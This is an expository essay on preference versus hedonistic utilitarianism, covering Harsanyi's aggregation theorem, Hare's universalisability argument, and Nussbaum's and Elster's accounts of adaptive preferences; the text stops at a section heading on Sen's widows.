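# Preference Utilitarianism, Hedonistic Utilitarianism and the Status Quo

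## Two utilitarian accounts of what is good for people

Utilitarianism is the view that acts, laws and institutions are right insofar as they produce the greatest total welfare. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Jeremy Bentham, who first stated the doctrine clearly in the eighteenth century, took welfare to be pleasure minus pain. Utilitarians who agree with him about this are called hedonistic utilitarians. Preference utilitarians, whose school developed in the twentieth century largely under the influence of economists, hold that welfare is the satisfaction of people's preferences. The two schools often give the same advice, since people often want what makes them happy. They disagree when someone wants something that will not make her happier, and both schools have difficulty with cases where people have learned to want, or to be content with, very little.

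### The parts of utilitarianism

An economist and a philosopher, Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, broke the doctrine into three claims. Consequentialism is a claim about action: choose by the states of affairs that will result. Welfarism is a claim about value: how good a state of affairs is depends on the welfare of the people in it and on nothing else. Sum-ranking is a claim about arithmetic: add up everyone's welfare, and the larger total is the better. If g₁ stands for the first person's welfare, g₂ for the second's and so on, the goodness G of a state of affairs with n people in it is

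G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

and the right act is the one with the highest G among those available.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. Sen showed in *Equality of What?* (1979) that welfarism alone does not require adding up people's welfare, since a welfarist might instead rank societies by how the worst-off person fares. For example, one arrangement might give three people welfare of 9, 9 and 3, while another gives each of them 6. A utilitarian chooses the first because its total is 21 rather than 18. Someone who looks to the worst-off chooses the second because nobody in it has less than 6. They accept the same welfare figures but rank the arrangements differently, so a complaint that utilitarians neglect equality is a complaint about sum-ranking, and it applies to both hedonists and preference utilitarians.

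The two schools disagree about what the g's measure, which the formula leaves open. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* lists hedonism as a separate principle, which a utilitarian can drop while keeping the other parts of the theory. Some philosophers give a third answer, a substantive account of the good on which certain things (friendship and knowledge are the usual examples) are good for people partly independently of whether they want or enjoy them.

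How utilitarians define welfare matters a great deal, because welfarism excludes so much else. Sen and Williams describe a moral principle as a rule about which information to ignore. Once utilitarians know each person's welfare, they ignore facts about who did what to whom and about how a person came by her desires. They can consider the origin of her desires only as a cause of future welfare, or by making it part of their definition of welfare.

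### Happiness, preference and satisfaction

For a hedonist, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Pleasure covers any experience that feels good, from eating a meal to finishing a long piece of work. Bentham measured it chiefly by intensity and duration, so two hours of a mild pleasure can equal one hour of a pleasure twice as strong. Because only experience counts, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people who live them, whatever else differs between them.

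Preference theories start from a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another. In the plain version, which Broome states but says few people defend as it stands, one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Philosophers often put the same idea in terms of desire. On the account in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), a person's life goes better as she gets what she wants and worse as she fails to get it, and stronger desires matter more.

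In the preference theory, a preference is satisfied when the world matches it, much as the number 3 satisfies the equation 2x = 6. The person need not feel anything or even know that the preference is satisfied. Broome's example is a parent who prefers that her children should prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, although she is dead and feels nothing. If "satisfaction" instead meant a feeling, as it does in ordinary speech, the preference theory would amount to hedonism.

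Taken strictly, this has odd results. Heathwood repeats a case of Derek Parfit's in which you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal illness and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he recovers without your hearing of it. On the unrestricted theory, your life has gone better. Most people find that hard to believe, and one response is to count only the matches a person is aware of. But then a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never discovers it and it changes nothing she experiences, though she may be strongly averse to it. Some philosophers reject that conclusion and keep the unrestricted theory, accepting that the stranger's recovery makes your life better. In what follows, satisfaction means only the match, whether or not the person knows of it.

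Preference utilitarians must also decide which of a person's preferences to count. Heathwood imagines a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie but does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries.

- His actual preference is the one he has now, whatever its causes and whatever mistakes lie behind it. He prefers eating the pie.
- His revealed preference is the one an observer infers from his choices. He takes a slice, and the observer concludes that he prefers pie to no pie.
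- His informed preference is the one he would have with full relevant information and careful reasoning. Knowing of the allergy, he would probably leave the pie alone.

Revealed preference is evidence of what someone prefers, but her choices also depend on her beliefs and the options available. A woman who takes the only job in her village has revealed nothing about how she ranks it against jobs that nobody offered her. Informed preference is meant to fix the theory itself. Most of those who identify welfare with preference satisfaction have made some fix of this kind. John Harsanyi, the economist whose version Sen and Williams discuss, separated a person's "manifest" preferences from the "true" ones he would have if he knew the facts and reasoned with care. However, a true preference may be one that nobody actually has. Sen and Williams point out that people who never come to want what they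 would rationally want may remain dissatisfied under the correct policy.

### A pleasant deception

Suppose that a woman's husband once had an affair. It is over, and the only other person who knows is a friend of hers. If the friend keeps quiet, the woman will live contentedly, at a happiness of 8. If the friend tells her, she will be hurt, partly recover, and live at a happiness of 5. She prefers to know the truth, and would still prefer the less happy life in which she knows it if someone described both lives to her in full. Suppose also that everyone else's welfare is the same either way, so the difference in total welfare depends only on hers.

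A hedonistic utilitarian favours silence because 8 is greater than 5. The woman's wish to know matters to him only insofar as it affects how she feels, and frustrating it does not reduce her pleasure if she never learns of the affair. A preference utilitarian favours telling her. Her preference already takes the 8 and the 5 into account, since she knows that the truth would hurt and still prefers to know it. If the friend keeps quiet, her preference is not satisfied, and on this view she is worse off for that, however cheerful she is.

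A hedonist would also tell her the secret if it were likely enough to come out later. Suppose that it comes out with probability p, and that her happiness would then be 1. The expected happiness of silence is 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p, which is greater than the 5 she would have if told now only when p is below 3/7. At an even chance of discovery it is 4.5, so the hedonist tells her. He does so to spare her a worse pain later, whereas the preference utilitarian would tell her even if discovery were impossible.

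The three kinds of preference can also differ here. In the case as described, her actual and informed preferences agree. If she instead said she wanted to know but on careful reflection would rather not, a theorist of actual preference would tell her and a theorist of informed preference would not. Her revealed preference is of little use, because she has never faced the choice and it would be hard to offer it to her without giving the secret away. She has chosen to stay married, but she did so believing that her husband was faithful.

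People's intuitions differ on whether the woman is better off deceived. They differ in the same way about the best-known thought experiment in the field, Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its user a lifetime of pleasant illusion.

The example gave happiness in amounts, 8 and 5, but gave preferences only as a ranking, and rankings cannot be added up. Broome notes that preference utilitarians need some measure of how strong preferences are, and that expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, can supply one. Suppose the woman's most preferred outcome (he was never unfaithful) has the value 1 and the deception has the value 0. The value of being told the truth then depends on which gamble between those two outcomes she would find exactly as good as being told the truth for certain. If it is a 40 per cent chance of the first and a 60 per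 cent chance of the second, the truth has the value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

That gives a scale for one person, but no way to tell whether her 0.4 is a stronger preference than someone else's 0.4. Broome reports that this problem led a great many economists to abandon utilitarianism. They kept only the Pareto principle, under which one state of affairs is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the reverse, a condition that seldom holds. Hedonists are not obviously better placed, since few people now share Bentham's confidence that one person's pleasure can be compared with another's on a common scale.

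### Three jobs for a theory of welfare

A theory of welfare can be used to explain what welfare is, to measure how people are doing, or to choose laws and institutions. People often argue about one of these uses while thinking of another.

If the deceived woman is worse off despite being content, hedonism is false as a definition of welfare, even if happiness surveys are still an excellent guide to how well most people are doing.

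An account of what welfare is can differ from the method used to measure it, as the work of the economist A. C. Pigou shows. Heathwood recounts that Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, a view close to Bentham's. To measure those states, Pigou proposed to approach them through money, by way of the desires that lead people to pay for things. He was thus a hedonist who used desires to measure welfare. Later welfare economists kept his method but held that welfare itself consists in preference satisfaction.

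In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, does not constitute well-being. In the companion chapter, *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), he argues that it can still be evidence of well-being, whatever one thinks well-being is. This evidence has well-known weaknesses. Cost-benefit analysts, who compare policies by what people would pay for the results, treat willingness to pay as a sign of preference and preference as a sign of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and McPherson observe that the second step fails when people want things for reasons other than their own interest, or when false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Informed-preference theorists can accept these problems without changing their definition of well-being,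 but the problems matter as much to hedonists who, like Pigou, rely on desires to measure well-being as they do to anyone else.

Broome describes Bentham as less interested in private morality than in government and law, and some modern economists have used utilitarianism in the same spirit to design taxes. But a definition of welfare does not settle how governments should choose laws and institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. Someone could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and also hold that the state must never interfere with their choices for their own good. A hedonist might want governments to go by what citizens ask for because he does not trust officials to judge anyone's happiness. The fear that a ministry of informed preferences would abuse its power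 is a good reason not to set one up, but it does not count against the view that welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences.

The friend with the secret can treat the woman's preference as given, but lawmakers face a complication. Sen and Williams note that institutions form and alter preferences, including any institutions a government might build to find out what people want. They also note that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom.

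Unjust conditions can shape what people want. A girl whose family and neighbours teach her to expect little schooling, little pay and no say in her own life may grow up wanting little of any of them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others call such desires adaptive preferences. If the girl's welfare consists in getting what she wants, a utilitarian may have no objection to the social arrangements that limited her desires, as long as those desires are satisfied.

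## The case for satisfying preferences

John Harsanyi gave the preference view its best-known modern defence. In a 1977 essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams's collection, he based it on a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Harsanyi accepted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He thought this could only mean that what a person is now trying to get conflicts with what he prefers at some deeper level. So he counted "true" preferences rather than manifest ones.

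### Why a person's own preferences should decide

Respect for persons is one reason to accept the principle. Suppose a man's doctor and family think he would be better off if he gave up mountaineering. He listens to them, gets his facts right and still prefers to climb. Many people would say the others have no right to stop him. A preference utilitarian goes further and says they are mistaken about what is good for him. Harsanyi made a similar objection to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who measured welfare by "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those involved in friendship and the appreciation of art. People want other things too, and Harsanyi could not see how anyone could prove that they should want only these.

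Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we can benefit a woman by giving her things that don't interest her and never will. The philosopher Peter Railton states a more general condition, that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. A desire theorist can explain why friendship and knowledge may seem good for everybody by pointing out that nearly everybody wants them. If someone has no interest in them, Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they do her no good as that they do. But a hedonist can also accept Railton's condition, provided that everyone finds pleasure attractive.

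People also care about things beyond their own experience. Harsanyi observed that when he gave a friend a present, his main purpose was to please the friend, not himself. Someone may likewise want to solve a problem or win a game more than they want the feeling that success brings. Harsanyi concluded that hedonism depends on an outdated psychology, but a hedonist about welfare can agree that people want many things besides pleasure and still hold that only pleasure makes their lives go better. His observation counts against hedonism only when combined with preference autonomy, the principle that what people want determines what is good for them.

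Many people favor satisfying preferences because they doubt that officials know people's interests better than they do themselves. A hedonist can share this doubt, because it assumes only that people are good judges of their own welfare. Preference theory holds that people's informed preferences make things good for them.

Harsanyi did not regard any of this as conservative. He admired the early utilitarians for testing institutions by their effect on welfare instead of deferring to tradition. He distrusted moral intuition because most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies had felt sure that their society's practices were right. Upbringing also shapes preferences, but Harsanyi's definition of "true" preferences corrects only for ignorance, poor reasoning and unsuitable states of mind.

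### Measuring preferences with lotteries

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the lottery method that gave the truth a value of 0.4 for the deceived woman. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) applies it to fruit. Suppose that Ann likes bananas best (value 1) and coconuts least (value 0). If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a 60 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, an apple has a value of 0.6 for her. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and the same lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a banana, a strawberry has a value of 0.3.

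These numbers also predict how she will rank other lotteries. Consider an even chance of an apple or a strawberry. Ann regards the apple as equivalent to a 60 per cent chance of a banana and the strawberry as equivalent to a 30 per cent chance, so the whole gamble is worth the same to her as a banana with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

This is the gamble's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. She will prefer the gamble to a strawberry but not to an apple.

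The method works only if Ann's preferences are orderly. She must be able to rank any two lotteries, and her preferences must not form a cycle. If she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it when we mix the same chance of a third prize into both. And no prize may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs all the others. The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale is arbitrary, just as the freezing point of water is 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, but on any such scale the step from apple to banana is 4/3 the size of the step from strawberry to apple.

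Some critics, including John Rawls, complained that numbers of this kind only measure people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi answered with the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. On average the ticket returns only $1, so he must care about winning $1,000 roughly a thousand times as much as he minds losing $5. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car and can spare the $5. Harsanyi thought the man's willingness to gamble shows how much the prize matters to him. Similarly, if someone risks her life to escape a government that bars her from university, we have good evidence that she wants an education very much.

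### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Bentham told legislators to add up everyone's welfare but gave no argument for adding in particular. Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. He imagined an observer who ranks lotteries over states of society from a moral point of view, and he made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the conditions for lottery-based utility.
- The observer's moral preferences satisfy them too.
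- The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is he, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, he prefers it as well.

If U₁ is the first person's lottery-based utility, U₂ the second's and so on, Harsanyi proved that the observer must rank states of society by a weighted sum

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

in which each weight a is a positive number. (His original version of the unanimity condition covered only indifference, which leaves open whether the weights are positive.)

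A numerical version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows why the values for each person are added together. Like Ann, Bob likes bananas best and coconuts least, and a strawberry has a value of 0.8 for him. On the observer's scale, giving both people bananas has a value of 1, and giving both coconuts has a value of 0. The problem is to find the value on this scale of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

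A coin toss could decide what Ann and Bob get in two ways. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them, and Bob is indifferent for the same reason. The observer must therefore be indifferent too. The joint toss is worth half the value of satisfying both people, because tails is worth nothing. The split toss is worth half the value of satisfying Ann alone plus half the value of satisfying Bob alone. So the value of satisfying both is the sum of the values of satisfying each.

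When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the observer has to follow Ann's ranking, on which an apple is worth 0.6 of a banana. If a banana for Ann alone is worth 0.5 to the observer, her apple is worth 0.3. If a banana for Bob alone is also worth 0.5, his strawberry is worth 0.4, and the total is 0.7.

Someone who cares about equality may reject the step at which the observer becomes indifferent between the two tosses. Ann and Bob always fare alike in the joint toss, but in the split toss one does well and the other does badly. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition for lotteries. They can still respect unanimity about outcomes that are certain. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about the observer's own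 preferences. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the only banana, the theory makes tossing a coin for it no better than handing it to Ann, though the toss seems fairer.

The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi added a symmetry condition that makes them equal, but equal weights mean little until someone compares Ann's scale with Bob's. He thought we make such comparisons all the time, for example when a family at the end of a trip has one nut left and must decide who needs it most. We imagine ourselves in another person's place, with her tastes and upbringing, and assume that people who are alike in these respects react in much the same way. Harsanyi admitted that no experiment could confirm this assumption, but pointed out that we also rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

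### Whether the theorem's numbers measure welfare

Sen accepted Harsanyi's proof but denied that it supports utilitarianism. He wrote in 1977 that the theorem yields "only linearity", in a passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). The theorem uses numbers that fit a person's choices between lotteries, and these need not rise in step with how well off she is.

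Suppose everyone's lottery-based utility is the square root of her welfare, an example adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. If Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, the total is about 3.2. Harsanyi's observer prefers the equal division, whereas a utilitarian is indifferent because total welfare is 10 in both. In effect the observer gives priority to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. A person with this utility function is also cautious about her own life, since she would rather have a welfare of 5 for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0. So the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life, but it does not determine either.

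Weymark (2012) added in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, that even the straight-line form of the sum is a convention. Squaring all of Ann's numbers does not change her ranking of the fruits, but the observer's ranking is then no longer a weighted sum of the numbers.

Harsanyi replied impatiently that Sen would let us choose policies by adding up lottery-based utilities but forbid us to call them a measure of welfare. Harsanyi said this amounted to a "camouflage operation". Greaves quotes the exchange and ultimately sides with Harsanyi, but says he failed to grasp Sen's point.

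Bernoulli's hypothesis can close the gap. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. Equal increases in welfare then correspond to equal increases in lottery-based utility. But the hypothesis also implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all her welfare is just as good for a person as keeping what she has. Broome, who has done much to popularise the theorem, calls the hypothesis implausible at first sight.

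Greaves argues that there was no gap to close, because the dispute is about the meaning of a word. A box with sides twice as long as another's could be called twice as big, or eight times as big because of its volume, and ordinary talk about size never settled which. She thinks the claim that one improvement in welfare is twice as great as another also had no settled meaning until decision theory arrived, and that Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to give it one.

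Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without redefining anything. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare, measured without reference to lotteries. They then assume that his ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. With some technical assumptions, they prove that his welfare numbers must be lottery-based utilities, and that any other observer who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of the same numbers. Anyone who doubts that lotteries reveal welfare can reject the assumption that the ranking extends this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have met Sen's criticism, and they do not derive equal weights. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that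 he and Sen had ignored, but did not accept that it settles the matter.

The objection is more serious for a hedonist than for a preference utilitarian. A hedonist wants to measure the amount of pleasure, and needs some reason to think that choices between lotteries follow it. A preference utilitarian wants to know how strong people's preferences are, and choices between lotteries at least express preferences. But he still has to explain why the numbers derived from a cautious woman's choices measure how much she wants things and not how much she dislikes risk.

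The theorem also does not support preferences over happiness as an account of welfare. Greaves states it in terms of what is better for each person and leaves open what makes something better for them. It is an argument for adding up people's welfare, and a hedonist who accepts its assumptions can use it too.

### Hare's argument from moral language

The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive preference utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words. In a 1976 essay, also in Sen and Williams, he held that moral judgements are prescriptive, meaning that they guide action as commands do. He also held that they are universalisable, meaning that anyone who makes one must judge every exactly similar situation the same way, whatever their own place in it.

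Suppose a man wants to practise the trumpet at midnight and his neighbour wants to sleep. If he judges that he ought to play, he must accept the same judgement if he were the neighbour. So he must imagine being the neighbour, with the neighbour's wish for sleep and without his own love of the trumpet. Hare borrowed from the philosopher C. I. Lewis the idea of occupying everyone's place in turn, in random order. The man's present desires count only when he comes to his own place. If the neighbour's desire to sleep is stronger than the man's desire to play, the man will prescribe silence. When many people are involved, he will prescribe whatever best satisfies their desires on the whole. Like Harsanyi, Hare counted the desires people would have if they were informed and clear-headed. He spoke of desires and not only pleasures because, in his sense of the word, to desire something is to assent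 to a prescription.

Harsanyi used a similar device. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he must ask which system he would choose if he had an equal chance of occupying every position in it. Harsanyi argued that a rational person would then choose the system with the highest average utility, (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as total utility.

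Hare counted all desires, including malicious ones. Because he treated ideals as a kind of desire, he weighed a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews against the victims' wishes. He admitted that if the Nazi's wish were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering, his theory would require people to satisfy it. But he argued that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that ordinary moral intuitions are not a reliable guide to cases that never arise. Harsanyi, by contrast, excluded malicious preferences from the calculation.

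A critic might accept that moral judgements are universal and still resist the rest of Hare's argument. The trumpeter can agree that he would want silence if he were the neighbour, but it does not obviously follow that he must now want silence for that imagined case, or that only the strength of the two desires matters. The step is harder to accept when the desire itself seems to be the problem. Someone who imagines being a girl who has learned to expect little can see that he would want little in her place, but he may still wish her to have more. Hare would tell him to disregard that wish because it is his and not hers, unless she would share it if she were informed and clear-headed.

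Peter Singer, a student of Hare's, took up the argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979), though he thought it persuasive but not conclusive. He used the preference view to explain what is wrong with killing. Killing a person who wants to go on living frustrates that preference, even though she will not be alive afterwards to mind. Heathwood lists Singer among the early philosophical advocates of the theory, although Singer later became a hedonist.

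### Preferences about other people's lives

If preferences can count after death, it is hard to say where they stop counting. On the unrestricted theory, the recovery of Parfit's stranger, which you wanted, makes your life go better even though you never hear of it. This follows because the theory allows things beyond a person's experience to affect her welfare, which was one of the reasons for preferring it to hedonism.

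The result is more troubling when a utilitarian adds up welfare. Suppose two patients are equally ill and want equally to live, but there is only one dose of the drug they both need. A newspaper has written about one of them, and ten thousand readers hope he recovers. If his recovery makes each reader's life go better, even for readers who never learn of it, he has a far stronger claim to the drug.

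Parfit considered a theory that counts only preferences about one's own life. Heathwood describes the philosopher Mark Overvold's test for identifying these preferences. On this test, a desire counts towards a person's welfare only if what she wants cannot be the case at a given time unless she exists at that time. The stranger can recover whether or not you exist, so your desire for his recovery does not count towards your welfare, nor do the newspaper readers' hopes count towards theirs. The deceived wife's desire to know the truth about her marriage does count, because she cannot know anything unless she exists.

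Overvold also worried about self-sacrifice. Suppose a soldier knowingly gives up his life to save his friends. If he does what he most wants, with full information, and getting what one most wants is always best for oneself, then he has sacrificed nothing. On Overvold's theory, satisfying his desire that his friends live does not count towards his welfare, so he can do what he most wants and be worse off. Heathwood thinks that even an unrestricted theory can allow for sacrifice if it adds up satisfactions over a whole life, because the outcome a person most wants may contain less total satisfaction for him.

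The restriction seems to exclude too much. A devoted football fan may want her team to win as much as she wants anything for herself, and the team could win without her. Parents may want above all that their children do well. It is odd to say that such people gain nothing when they get what they wanted. Counting only the satisfactions a person is aware of would still count the fan's victory and the parents' pride, but it does not solve the problem of the undiscovered affair.

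Neither restriction excludes a woman's preference for little schooling or no say in her own household. It is a preference about her own life, and she will usually know whether it has been satisfied.

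## Nussbaum's argument that desire adapts to injustice

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum argues that a society choosing its basic laws should not rely on a woman's wish for little schooling or no say at home, because unjust laws and customs may have produced that wish. The argument is in the chapter "Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options". She published a shorter version under the same title in a 2001 journal symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy.

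Nussbaum asks when existing preferences are a good basis for the principles a constitution should guarantee, such as political liberty or equal rights at work. She allows that preferences may be a useful guide to other public decisions. But she thinks the defects that make them a bad basis for a constitution also make them a poor measure of how well people are living.

### Between subjective welfarism and platonism

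Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. One of them, subjective welfarism, holds that all existing preferences count equally and that society should choose by aggregating them. She admires its respect for people and its reluctance to impose anything alien on them. But it gives critics no grounds to object to an unjust institution once the victims have accepted it. If a labourer has come to regard unequal pay as inevitable, the subjective welfarist has to leave it in place.

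At the other extreme, platonism holds that what people want is basically irrelevant to what is good or just. (Nussbaum doubts that Plato himself believed this.) A platonist looks for an independent argument that something is valuable, however far the conclusion departs from what people want. This view takes justice seriously but ignores what people have learned from their own lives. It would give no weight to the fact that women who have obtained clean water are glad to have it.

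Hardly anyone holds subjective welfarism or platonism in its pure form. Nussbaum names the economist Milton Friedman and the American jurist Robert Bork as real subjective welfarists, and says that probably no modern writer on social welfare is a thoroughgoing platonist. Harsanyi is not a subjective welfarist in her sense, because he counts informed preferences and excludes malicious ones. Refuting subjective welfarism therefore does not automatically refute his view, and Nussbaum has separate objections to his way of correcting preferences and to the philosopher Richard Brandt's.

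### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum bases much of her argument on women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She hated the beatings but seems to have thought a wife had to put up with them, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him, and a loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, helped change her life. She now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum uses her story to argue that someone can dislike what is done to her and still lack the idea that she is entitled to better. Nussbaum is unsure whether to call Vasanti's earlier attitude a preference.

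Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not complain about any of this, think it wrong, or spend time wishing for another arrangement. She had adapted more deeply than Vasanti, who at least knew that her situation was bad.

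The third case concerns basic health. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also began washing more often and protecting their food from flies. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they immediately said they were cleaner.

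Nussbaum describes two steps in such a change. A woman comes to see that her situation is bad, and she comes to see herself as a citizen with a right to something better. Vasanti needed only the second step, but Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh needed both.

The village programme also made its participants much more discontented, and they were protesting before they had got what they asked for. Someone who judged the programme at that point by satisfaction alone might have called it a failure.

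The case is limited evidence of what the women used to want, because Nussbaum met them after the programme and her account of their earlier feelings depends largely on their memories. Also, a malnourished woman who thinks she is well fed has a false belief, which Harsanyi's theory would correct without referring to justice. Jayamma is a harder case for his theory, because she knew what the men earned and what her husband did with his money.

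### The argument step by step

Nussbaum does not number her premises, but the argument can be set out as follows.

1. Basic political principles should make it possible to criticise unjust institutions, including those that their victims accept.
2. People's desires adapt to the lives they know. Habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can lead them to want less for themselves than justice would give them.
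3. If we choose principles by aggregating all existing preferences on equal terms, these adapted desires count as much as any others, and where enough people have adapted we will endorse the injustice.
4. Existing preferences are therefore not a sound foundation for basic political principles.
5. Some adaptation is harmless. To distinguish it from the harmful kind we need an account of the goods to which people are entitled, and no rule about how preferences should be formed can take its place.
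6. It matters in itself when people lack these goods, whether or not they mind.
7. Basic political principles should therefore start from an account of central goods, and people's desires should have only a supporting role.

The first four steps target subjective welfarism. A welfarist could reject the first premise and say that an institution cannot be unjust if it satisfies everyone who lives under it. Few utilitarians would want to say this, since they have usually prided themselves on criticising widely accepted customs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein strengthens the third premise by arguing that laws help create the preferences that people then use to justify them.

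Harsanyi could accept everything up to step 4 and reply that a constitution should rest on informed preferences. To answer him, Nussbaum needs premise 5 or 6. Premise 6 would give her a reason to begin with goods even if someone found a reliable way to correct every adapted desire.

### Mill and Elster on contentment with little

The second premise has a long history. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill compared men and women to feudal lords and their vassals, who also grew used to their places. Lords kept their power by force, but Nussbaum quotes Mill on what husbands wanted: "Men do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments." Mill argued that men had therefore used the whole of education to teach girls that the ideal woman is submissive. He thought this training also shaped sexual desire, so that men found submissiveness attractive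 and women believed they had to be submissive to attract men.

Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, made a similar complaint about British rule. Writing in a British prison, he compared Indians to servants in an English country house who had come to accept their place below stairs and hoped at most for promotion to the upper rooms.

Mill was a utilitarian, so his example raises the question of whether utilitarians can criticise adapted desires. Nussbaum thinks Mill criticises them by relying on a theory of liberty and equality, since he says the chief benefit of reform is that justice will govern the relations between men and women. But she also reports that he believed people who have lived both with and without liberty prefer to have it. A utilitarian can use that belief to criticise what people want now by appealing to what they would want after more experience.

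The political theorist Jon Elster gave the first precise account of adaptation in "Sour grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would then see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has changed in this way, by a process that the person neither chooses nor notices.

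He distinguishes this process from similar ones. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less has planned his own character. A couple who marry partly to make it harder to leave each other have restricted their options because of what they prefer, whereas the fox's preference results from the restriction. A man who misses a promotion and decides that his superiors fear his ability has changed his beliefs. If he decides instead that the top job is not worth having, he has changed his preference, as the fox did.

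Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to the city and comes to prefer it. If he would prefer the country again after moving back, he has only adapted to his surroundings, but if he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something about it. Elster thinks utilitarians can accommodate learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who know both ways of life. They cannot do the same with adaptation, because the labourer's preference changes with where he lives.

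Elster, unlike Mill, finds it implausible that rulers deliberately induce contentment in their subjects. Rulers benefit when people are content with little, but people adapt because they would find constant frustration intolerable. On this account, preferences can adapt to injustice without anyone planning it.

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose industry makes people richer but raises their desires even faster. The figures below, invented to fit his assumptions, give people's total satisfaction with three ways of life.

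| Way of life | By pre-industrial desires | By industrial desires |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 4 |
| Early industrial | 8 | 7 |
| Richer industrial | 9 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live the life they like best, with a satisfaction of 10. Afterwards they would not go back, because they now rate the old life at 4 and the new one at 7, but they wish for a still richer society, which they rate at 9. A utilitarian who knows only how people rank these lives cannot say whether industrialisation was an improvement, because the old desires favour staying and the new ones favour change. One who can measure satisfaction compares 10 with 7 and has to conclude that early industrialisation was a mistake.

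Elster finds this unacceptable. He argues that people gain autonomy when they stop fitting their wants to their circumstances, and that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He concedes a gap in the argument, since some of the frustration may come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could perhaps disregard. The example is awkward for hedonists as well as preference utilitarians, because contentment that comes from resignation may feel like any other contentment.

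### Sen's widows

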